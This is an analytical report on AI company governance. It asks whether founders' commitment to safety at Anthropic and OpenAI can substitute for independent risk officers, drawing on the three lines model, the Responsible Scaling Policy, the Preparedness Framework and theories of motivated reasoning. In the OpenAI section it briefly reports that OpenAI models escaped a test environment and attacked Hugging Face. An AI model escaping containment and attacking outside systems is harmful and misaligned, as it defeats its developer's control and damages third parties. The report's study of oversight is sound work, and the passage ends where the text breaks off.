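# Whether founder commitment to a safety mission can substitute for independent risk oversight

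## What risk oversight means and who holds it in AI companies

Risk oversight means checking, and where necessary overruling, the decisions of people who take risks on a company's behalf. In companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, the decision is often whether to release a new model when its engineers want customers to have it and competitors are close behind. Someone has to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems or escape its developer's control. Most of the people who would be harmed have no part in that decision.

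At Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, the final judgment belongs largely to founders. Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive (CEO) of Anthropic, and Sam Altman holds the same positions at OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 and present it as a safety-oriented company. OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, benefits all of humanity. In this report, "founder commitment" means a founder's sincere and lasting wish to put safety ahead of profit or growth. Such commitment is one kind of safeguard, and an overseer whom the founder does not control is another. Whether founder commitment can replace such an overseer depends on what overseers do and who does that work now.

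### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies divide risk work according to the three lines model, or three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply the version published in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body.

The first line consists of the people whose work involves taking the risk, which in an AI company means the researchers and product teams. They also manage the risk day to day by looking for ways a model could cause harm, estimating how likely and how bad each would be, and then retraining the model or restricting access to it. Responsibility runs from project leads up to the executives in charge of products or research, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer.

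The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, usually with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. They provide expertise the researchers lack and also monitor and challenge how they handle risk, though the specialists are still part of management.

Internal audit is the third line. Its staff examine the work of the first two lines and report to the board of directors, not to the executives. Schuett argues that outside directors need an ally inside the company who does not answer to the executives, because these directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them. The board sits above all three lines and can replace the CEO.

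Decision power separates the first line from the second. In Schuett's example, a legal team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for the company's compliance with the law, and to the second if it only writes opinions for others to act on. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who approves releases belongs to the first line, whatever their title, because they are taking risks on the company's behalf.

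Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and the model became popular afterwards. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories used the model. Its popularity elsewhere is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk.

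It also has critics. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that second-line staff in financial institutions often sit too close to the profit-seeking staff and adopt their appetite for risk. They also argued that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge what the business does. Both problems are hard to fix at once in an AI company, because the surest way to find an overseer who understands a frontier model is to choose someone from the group that built it, and that person will be close to the other builders.

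### Independence and dual-hatting

An overseer is independent when the person they oversee has no power over them and they have no stake in the decision. Independence has several parts, and an overseer can have some without the others.

Independence depends first on who can appoint and remove the risk officer, because an officer whom the CEO can dismiss has to weigh every objection against keeping the job. A bonus tied to growth or a shipping date creates a similar conflict. The reporting line determines whether a warning the CEO rejects reaches anyone else with the power to act, so Schuett recommended that the chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the CEO. Access to information matters just as much. Second-line teams have a known weakness, which is that they may see only what the first line chooses to show them and may not realise it. Finally, an overseer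 with a stake in the outcome, such as shares or a scientific reputation that rests on the model, gains from approving it.

An outside director with no shares and a secure seat can meet all of these conditions except access to information, while a co-founder who reads all the test results may meet only that one.

Dual-hatting means that one person holds both a business or research role and the role meant to check it. An example is a chief scientist who directs the training of models and also certifies that they are safe. Such a person understands the evidence, hears about problems early and has the standing to make colleagues listen. But a check works because a second person reviews the decision, and dual-hatting removes that person, so even a scrupulous chief scientist has nobody else in the checking role to notice what they missed.

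### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic manages catastrophic risk through its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that it first published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and on December 2 Anthropic still listed it as current. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main instrument is the Risk Report, a public account every three to six months of how dangerous the company's models are and why it believes that their benefits justify the risk. The report passes through four steps:

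1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. These two people make the final determination on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
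4. The CEO and RSO then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the directors.

Ordinarily, the directors and trustees learn of a decision after the CEO and RSO have made it. They can then object, and the board has its usual powers over management, but the procedure does not require their consent.

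The policy does require the board and the LTBT to consent in one situation. Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway, so its own adds little, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring further approval here is sensible, because "others are doing it too" can excuse almost anything. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the role was major, and the CEO and RSO handle the report first. It also doesn't say what happens if the CEO and RSO disagree.

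Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a set schedule, so it can release a new model between reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves the relevant deployment decisions.

That approval is one of six duties Anthropic lists for the post. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and oversees its implementation, including whether the work has enough resources. The RSO also handles reports of possible noncompliance and makes judgment calls on what the policy means. So one person helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models, and hears complaints about violations. Reviewing contracts and overseeing compliance are second-line work, but approving a deployment is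 a decision, which by Schuett's test puts the RSO in the first line.

The policy has no provision on who appoints the RSO, who can remove them or how the company pays them. It sets much stricter conditions for the outside experts who sometimes review Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have family ties, romantic relationships or shared living arrangements with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. None of these conditions applies to the RSO, and a co-founder with shares could not meet the financial one.

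Co-founders have nevertheless held the job. The commitment to appoint an RSO dates from the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, took over, according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*. Schuett's scheme places the heads of technology and science at the top of the first line, so both appointments were clear cases of dual-hatting. Kaplan probably still holds the post, but the public documents do not confirm this. Version 3.4 refers to the officer only by title, and its changelog mentions no successor, though it does not mention the 2024 handover either.

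The handover coincided with a change that gave the officer's judgment more weight. Under the original policy, results on predefined tests were supposed to trigger stronger precautions. Version 2.0, introduced in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), replaced those tests with a requirement to make a case that a model was still far enough from dangerous capabilities. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that precautions now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Anthropic's reason was that predefined tests can miss emerging risks, be too conservative, and go out of date quickly. That is a good reason to prefer judgment to an outdated test, but the critic had a point, because the precautions then depend almost entirely on who is judging.

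Some parts of the policy constrain the two decision-makers. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument. Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients that includes the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, one recipient must be a board member. The RSP itself has no matching provision for complaints about the CEO. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. In March 2026 it published an expanded version of this procedure, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

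About once a year Anthropic also commissions an outside party to review whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. Because the review covers only procedure, a reviewer could confirm that the experts wrote their draft, that colleagues commented and that the board received its copy, without forming any view on whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy shows the kind of lapse such a check can find. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, a gap that could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic itself judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

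The company can change the document that sets out these arrangements. The CEO and RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

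### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. According to Stokel-Walker, the framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group assess a model's risks and recommend safeguards, and the CEO or the CEO's designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In the three lines model, the advisory group is a second-line body that can challenge release decisions but does not make them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, is outside the management chain and has the authority to halt a release.

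OpenAI separates adviser from decision-maker more clearly than Anthropic, where the officer who oversees the policy also approves the outcome. However, Anthropic's procedure names two decision-makers, while OpenAI's requires only one. If OpenAI's advisory group recommends against a release and the CEO disagrees, the CEO's view prevails unless the foundation's committee steps in.

OpenAI's more recent documents add little about the decision itself. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while stating that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.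 The document does not identify who accepts the risk, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for that information.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked beneath the advisory group and assessed catastrophic risks. The reported move came a few weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. If OpenAI is right, Jain can see all of those risks together, but the reporting line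 still runs through management and not to the board.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews give people more chances to say no, but the CEO or a delegate still appears to make the final decision. The evidence for this is thin, because Stokel-Walker, who reported it one day after OpenAI's publication, relied on the Preparedness Framework, the document under revision.

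### How twelve companies compare

Anthropic and OpenAI have at least described who advises and who decides, which is more than many of their competitors have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. It gives each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations from the framework and reasons for the score.

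Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median score on risk governance, which covers who decides and who verifies, was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap between the median and the best available practice was the largest of the four areas. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced models, but better governance needs no scientific breakthrough. Companies in other industries have known for decades how to have a risk officer report to the board.

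The most relevant criterion here was whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it documents in detail the role of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which Stelling and colleagues treated as similar. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, scored 25% each for mentioning an adjacent role. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit. At most of the companies, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

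These figures measure company documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also involved subjective judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The figures predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's framework of May 2026. A good score for having a risk officer doesn't show that the officer is independent. Anthropic, for example, earned its 75% while a co-founder who was also its chief science officer held the post.

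### Two claims about commitment

Day to day, both companies already rely heavily on their leaders' commitment. Someone defending this arrangement might be making either of two claims.

The stronger claim, the substitution claim, is that founder commitment makes independent risk oversight unnecessary. If it is true, a company with a committed founder would be no more dangerous without independent overseers, and dual-hatting would do no harm. The weaker claim is that commitment helps oversight to work. A committed founder gives the risk team staff and computing power, shows it the bad test results along with the good ones, and accepts a refusal from the risk officer without looking for a replacement. Someone who accepts the weaker claim can still want a risk officer whom the founder cannot dismiss.

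The two claims require different evidence. If committed founders spent more on safety than hired managers do, that would support the weaker claim. It would do little to support the substitution claim, because a large safety budget does not show what happens when the founder is mistaken. Supporting substitution would require cases in which a committed founder whom nobody could overrule caught the errors that an independent overseer would have caught.

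Schuett considers the objection that able and willing people matter more than the structure they work in, and replies that a company needs both. Anthropic does not claim in its own policy that commitment can replace independent oversight either. In its recommendations for the whole industry, it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. It also recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should have controls that limit even their own CEO's ability to get around the rules on how staff may use the models. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, and until a third party takes on the role of judging its safety arguments, its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether they are adequate.

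## The case for committed founders as overseers

Anthropic defended founder control to investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company calls seven of its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They would be stewards on behalf of everyone whom advanced AI might help or harm, since the company's legal purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

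Anthropic does not go as far as claiming that founder commitment can replace independent oversight. Its trust still elects most of the directors, and the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But a defender of founder oversight can go further, using the prospectus to argue that someone who started a company to make AI safe, and who understands the technology, will stop dangerous releases more reliably than a risk officer hired for the job.

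### The founders' record and the 80% pledge

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished in full by Ya Libnan, includes two other passages from the filing that help explain Anthropic's confidence. Anthropic lists among its advantages a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety work strengthen each other. It also tells investors that it chose not to build some "commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generation models, so that it could put its computing power into research and safety.

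Leaving out a whole line of products is some evidence that the leaders will pass up revenue. It is weaker evidence of a sacrifice for safety, because some of the computing power went to research that makes models more capable. The remark about culture is less useful, because the case for committed founders concerns the releases where capability and safety conflict. If the two always strengthened each other, no founder would have to choose between them and commitment would hardly matter.

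Anthropic warns investors that its structure may produce decisions that hurt its financial interests. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of how often the founders would act on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the founders are more committed than the prospectus suggests, but an outsider reading it cannot distinguish them from founders whose commitment has faded.

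Each of the seven founders has also pledged 80% of their personal shares in the company to philanthropic causes, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledges were worth $112 billion at the price of the November share offering, according to Canelakes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). However, the filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give the money or who will receive it. They also cannot sell most of their shares for several months, and some of them for up to a year.

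At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion on average, so a founder who keeps the pledge to give shares away will still have about $4 billion. Even so, the pledge is evidence that the founders care about something besides getting rich, and it weakens one obvious motive for a reckless release. It does not remove the financial stake, because a founder who plans to give shares away still wants them to be worth more so that charity gets more money. A generous founder might even find a risky release easier to justify for that reason. The pledge also addresses a concern about inequality, which is separate from whether a model is safe.

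### The hired officer and a release decision

Defenders of founder oversight argue that a hired overseer can have good reasons to approve a model. Suppose an AI company hires a compliance officer from a bank. The CEO sets the officer's pay and can fire them. The officer did not build the models and cannot tell a good test from a poor one, so they check that the research team ran every test on the list. If a model then causes harm, the officer can show that the checks were completed. If the officer blocks a model that would have been harmless, the company loses money and the CEO blames the officer.

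Suppose the company is deciding whether to release a model, and the release is worth 100 to it, in any unit of money. There is a 3% chance that the model will cause harm costing 10,000, nearly all of it to people outside the company. The expected harm is 0.03 × 10,000 = 300, so on average the release leaves the world 200 worse off.

Suppose the harm from a launch is valued at 300. A manager who gives that harm a tenth of its weight counts it as 30 and goes ahead. Even a well-meaning manager might do this, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so most of the loss would fall on others, and the manager's bonus may depend on the launch. A founder who gives the harm its full weight counts it as 300 and refuses. The compliance officer may also count it as 300, but has to persuade a boss who counts it as 30.

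In this example, a moderate degree of commitment prevents the harm without outside supervision. If *w* is the weight a founder gives to harm to outsiders, the release looks worthwhile to them only when 100 is greater than 300 × *w*, that is, when *w* is below one third. A founder who cares half as much about strangers as about the company counts the harm as 150 and therefore refuses.

But everyone in this example knows that the risk is 3%. If the founder estimated it at below 1%, they would calculate an expected harm of less than 100, even counting the harm in full, and would release the model. Commitment changes how much weight the founder gives the harm, but the founder still has to estimate the risk correctly.

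### Shared goals and the need for policing

Employers supervise workers partly because workers may want something different. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modeled what changes when a worker cares about the result. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to make, and that effort determines the probability that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe effort, so it offers a bonus for success. The worker's effort equals the bonus plus whatever success is worth to the worker. In the simplest case, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker.

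Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who personally values success at 0.4 succeeds more often, 50% of the time, for a smaller bonus of 0.1.

In the argument for founder oversight, the founder is the motivated worker and the public is the employer. Much safety work is hard for an outsider to observe. A team may spend another week trying to provoke dangerous answers from a model, or stop once the results look good enough, and the report can read much the same either way. A founder who cares about the outcome orders the extra week even when no rule requires it.

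*Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by the management scholars James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, describes a steward as a manager who gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving themselves. Close control can make such a manager perform worse because it takes away the discretion that motivated them. By this reasoning, a founder who has to defend every decision to a suspicious risk officer may come to treat safety as the officer's responsibility and put their energy into getting decisions past the officer.

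This comes closer to the substitution claim than anything else defenders of founder oversight offer. If policing a committed founder adds cost and frustration but catches no problems, a company would be better off without it.

The argument depends on the founder's commitment being real. Davis and colleagues warn that an owner who closely controls a true steward will frustrate that manager, while an owner who trusts a self-interested manager invites that manager to take advantage. In most companies, either mistake costs money and the owner can recover. When misplaced trust could lead to a dangerous release, it is a much worse mistake than excessive control.

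The example shows roughly how sure one would have to be of a founder to do without an independent check. The bad release does a net harm of 200. Suppose a check would always stop it, but would cause delay and irritation equivalent to a harm of 5. The check is then worth having if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the founder would wrongly go ahead, and few people could be sure enough of anyone to rule that out. The case for relying on the founder is stronger if most releases are harmless, because the check delays every release. If only one release in ten is like this one, the check is worth having only if the founder would get the dangerous one wrong more than 25% of the time. This is a serious point in the founders' favour, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. If the harm were 100,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall from 25% to under 2%.

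Both theories are also about motive. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker knows what success would be and only has to try. The theory doesn't cover someone who tries hard but is mistaken, and even the most devoted founder would benefit from an overseer who catches honest mistakes. Besley and Ghatak also noted that matching people by mission can make an organisation conservative and resistant to new ideas. Founders who agree about what safety requires may be slow to notice when they are all wrong.

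The steward that Davis and colleagues describe is loyal to the organisation, but in the example most of the harm falls outside it. A founder who identifies strongly with Anthropic may want Anthropic to win, especially if they believe in a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front raises its competitors' standards. For stewardship to protect the public, the founder has to be loyal to the mission even when that is bad for the company.

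### Technical knowledge and early warning

Founders of AI companies often understand the technology better than anyone they could hire to check it. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, helped write *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) at OpenAI. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. Kaplan and McCandlish are the two co-founders who have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

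Technical knowledge matters more in an overseer now that Anthropic relies on arguments that its models are safe and has given up most of its predefined tests. A compliance officer can confirm that a model scored below a threshold, but it takes a researcher to judge whether the model lacks the ability or the testers prompted it badly.

Founders may also hear bad news sooner. A researcher who sees a model do something strange is likely to tell the head of research, perhaps the same afternoon. The compliance officer finds out when someone in research decides to write it up, which is the weakness Schuett identified in second-line teams. In a company that trains and releases models within months, a delay of a few weeks can mean the officer learns of a problem after customers have the model.

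The case for committed founders assumes that they can judge the risks soundly, which takes more than skill at building models. Someone who knows how a model's abilities grow with its size may not know whether a novice could follow its instructions for growing a pathogen. Founders need advisers on biology and security as much as a hired risk officer does.

Whether a founder hears about a problem first also depends on whether staff are willing to raise it. A founder has power over staff careers and may have designed what they would be criticising. Some founders are easier to bring bad news to than others. The "truth-seeking" culture in the prospectus is Anthropic's description of itself.

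The comparison is also slightly unfair because it compares a good founder with a poor officer. If the company replaces the former banker with an experienced AI researcher who has the raw test results and a technical staff, much of the gap closes. Some of it may remain, since few people understand frontier models and have no ties to a company that builds them. But if the founders' advantage is what they know, they can share it. The argument is a good reason to include founders when a company assesses a model, but no reason to exclude an independent overseer.

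### Making a refusal stick

Refusing to release a finished model is expensive, and the people who lose out will push back. Engineers have spent months on the model, the sales team may have promised it to customers, and a competitor may announce something similar next week. The refusal won't protect anyone if the company gives in and releases the model days later.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which usually belongs to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior chooses the project if she learns enough to do so. Otherwise, she approves what an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are close enough,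 because the alternative is to choose blindly or do nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a risk officer with a formal veto. Suppose the officer learns enough to form an independent view on only 30% of releases, while the founder is well informed on 90%. The officer makes a real decision on that 30% and otherwise goes along with the founder whenever the founder is informed. Although the officer has formal authority over every release, the founder effectively decides 63% of them (0.7 × 0.9), about twice the officer's share. On the remaining 7%, neither knows enough and the company does nothing.

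Defenders of founder oversight conclude that a company should give formal authority to the person who will have the real authority anyway. They can add that a founder has standing with the staff as well as information. The founder hired many of them, persuaded them to join for the sake of the mission, and can tell them that a refusal is what the company is for. A Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, as an example of the company holding back for safety reasons. A newly hired officer would have found the same restriction harder to defend to colleagues, though nobody can know whether such an officer would have failed.

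A founder with the standing to enforce a refusal can also force a release, possibly over the doubts of engineers. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning has the same limit, since deferring to a better-informed founder makes sense only if the founder and the officer want the same thing. Amodei has shown some unease about this kind of power. In February, Fortune (2026) reported him saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the AI industry in general.

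A founder can also lend this standing to someone else. If the founder tells the whole company in advance that the risk officer's refusal is final, and then accepts a painful refusal, the officer's formal authority becomes real. Probably no one else could do this as convincingly. On this argument, founders have an important role in oversight, but that role is compatible with having an independent officer and may be most valuable when there is one.

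### Protection from investors

Shareholders can overrule even a founder whom the whole staff would follow. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani addressed this problem in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean an entrepreneur's plan for a business whose value the entrepreneur cannot prove to outsiders. Investors who do not see that value may abandon the plan when early results disappoint. A founder who controls the votes can carry on, and investors can reasonably agree to this because they share in the profits if the founder is right.

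Precautions against catastrophe are even harder to justify to investors than a business plan. When they work, nothing happens, and shareholders see only the revenue the company gave up. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before it went public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so with one vote per share, other shareholders could have outvoted him and his co-founders. Under the prospectus, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

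In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example of a company without such protection. Gadinis said that when Elon Musk offered a very high price for Twitter in 2022, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by turning it down, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to own the company. A founder with a majority of the votes could have refused to sell.

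Investors have not obviously suffered from founder control. Among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Founders who can demand extra votes probably have more promising companies to begin with. The figures also measure returns to shareholders rather than harm to the public, and studies that compare the profits of founder-led firms have the same limitation.

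Goshen and Hamdani's theory is also about profit. The founder and investors both want profit but disagree about how to achieve it, and the company's results eventually show who was right. When a company gives up revenue to protect people outside it, however, its investors bear the cost and may never get a return. That can still be the right decision, but the justification is the public benefit. Goshen and Hamdani also want the law to protect minority shareholders when a controlling owner does business with the company for private gain. So even under their theory, controlling owners do not judge their own conflicts of interest.

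Gadinis used his example to explain the purpose of a public benefit charter, which allows directors to weigh the public good against a high bid, whoever founded the company. A trust that elects the directors could offer similar protection. The need to keep investors away from safety decisions is therefore a reason to give control to someone else, and founders are one candidate among several.

In the release example, voting control helps a founder who estimates the expected harm at 300 but whose shareholders want them to act as though it were 30. It doesn't help if the founder has misjudged the risk and estimates the harm at 50. The argument therefore supports protecting founders from investors, but it has no bearing on whether they also need protection from their own mistakes.

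### Whether commitment lasts and successors share it

Each of these arguments also depends on the founders' commitment and judgment lasting. The seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is a good sign because groups of founders often fall out. But Anthropic was a much smaller company for most of that time. According to Sataua, its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The founders have therefore had little time to show how they behave when a delay costs billions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

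Founders also leave. At Anthropic, a founder drops out of the group that controls the special votes by resigning, dying or selling too many shares, and the company can remove one for cause. The group of seven does not include Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, as Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). Relying on founder commitment therefore means relying on a particular group of people that will shrink over time.

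The best reply, from Besley and Ghatak's work, is that organisations with a mission tend to attract people who share it, so the next generation of leaders may be nearly as committed as the first. Canelakes reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares, which is some evidence for this. The company adds up to three shares for each one pledged, which makes the choice easier, but employees still give up the money.

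Self-selection for commitment works best when the job pays less than the alternatives, because people who mainly want money go elsewhere. That may have been true of Anthropic in 2021, but it is much less true now that the company is worth about $1.5 trillion and its CEO received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options. A future CEO could want the job for the mission, the money or both, and might not be sure which mattered more.

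Some independent risk officers will also have poor successors, but a board can replace a poor risk officer without changing the rest of the company. If the founder's commitment is the only safeguard, a less committed successor takes over both the decision to release a model and the only check on that decision.

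## The case that commitment cannot replace independence

People who think commitment cannot replace independent oversight can grant that a founder is sincere, will remain sincere, and cares as much about strangers as about the company. They object that the founder's judgment can still be biased. A founder who has spent a year building a model wants it to be safe enough to release, and wanting this makes them more likely to conclude that it is, usually without noticing the bias.

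In the earlier example, a release was worth 100 and had a 3% chance of causing harm of 10,000. Suppose a founder who counts that harm in full estimates the risk at 0.8%. They calculate an expected harm of 0.008 × 10,000 = 80, which is less than 100, and release the model. The actual expected harm is 300, so the release leaves the world 200 worse off on average, just as it would under a manager who cared little about outsiders.

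More commitment would barely help this founder. To refuse at an estimate of 0.8%, they would have to count each unit of harm to strangers as more than 1.25 units, and so care more about strangers than about the company. A personal stake doesn't guarantee a better estimate either. OceanGate's founder died in 2023 aboard a submersible he had judged safe. The critics doubt that a founder should produce that estimate alone.

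### How motivated reasoning works on safety tests

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. The second group still tries to be rational, and accepts the conclusion only after finding a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But their search is biased, because they recall facts and rules that support the answer they want and leave others unexamined. They do not realise that a different wish would have led them to different facts, so they have what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists, called an "illusion of objectivity".

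Safety tests leave plenty of room for this kind of search. Suppose a model helps a group of novices get through most of the steps for growing a dangerous pathogen. A founder who hopes to release it may reasonably ask whether the novices were unusually able, whether the test was easier than real laboratory work, and whether a textbook would have helped them as much. But if the novices had failed, the same founder might never have asked whether the testers prompted the model badly or stopped too soon. A colleague who reviewed any one of these questions would find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in which results the founder chooses to question.

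Small errors of this kind also multiply. Suppose harm requires three things: the model gives an attacker real help (30%), the attacker gets past the safeguards (20%), and the attack then succeeds (50%). The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%. If the founder estimates these at 19%, 13% and 32%, the product is about 0.8%. Each estimate is only about a third too low, and on questions this uncertain nobody could call any of them dishonest.

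Kunda also stressed that people come to believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows, and that they often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is strong. The objection to founder oversight is therefore weak when a test gives a clear result, since a founder can hardly reinterpret a failure against a pass mark they set a year earlier. It is much stronger for the safety arguments that Anthropic has relied on since 2024, which leave much more room for interpretation.

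Founders who are known for warning about AI may be biased towards alarm, as defenders of founder oversight can point out. Amodei has spent years telling people that the technology is dangerous, and wanting to be proved right could raise his estimate of a model's risk. But a founder can be pessimistic about AI in general and optimistic about their own model. The more dangerous they think the technology is, the more they may want their own careful company to stay ahead of its rivals, which is a reason to release. And if a founder does lean towards alarm, the company will hold back harmless models, a mistake that an independent reviewer could also correct.

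### Litigants and auditors

Psychologists once had a strong objection to research on motivated reasoning, which was that people who reach flattering conclusions may simply have prior beliefs that make those conclusions plausible. A founder who thinks their model is safe may likewise have good grounds for thinking so. Experimenters can address this objection by assigning people to a side at random, so that the two sides start with the same beliefs on average.

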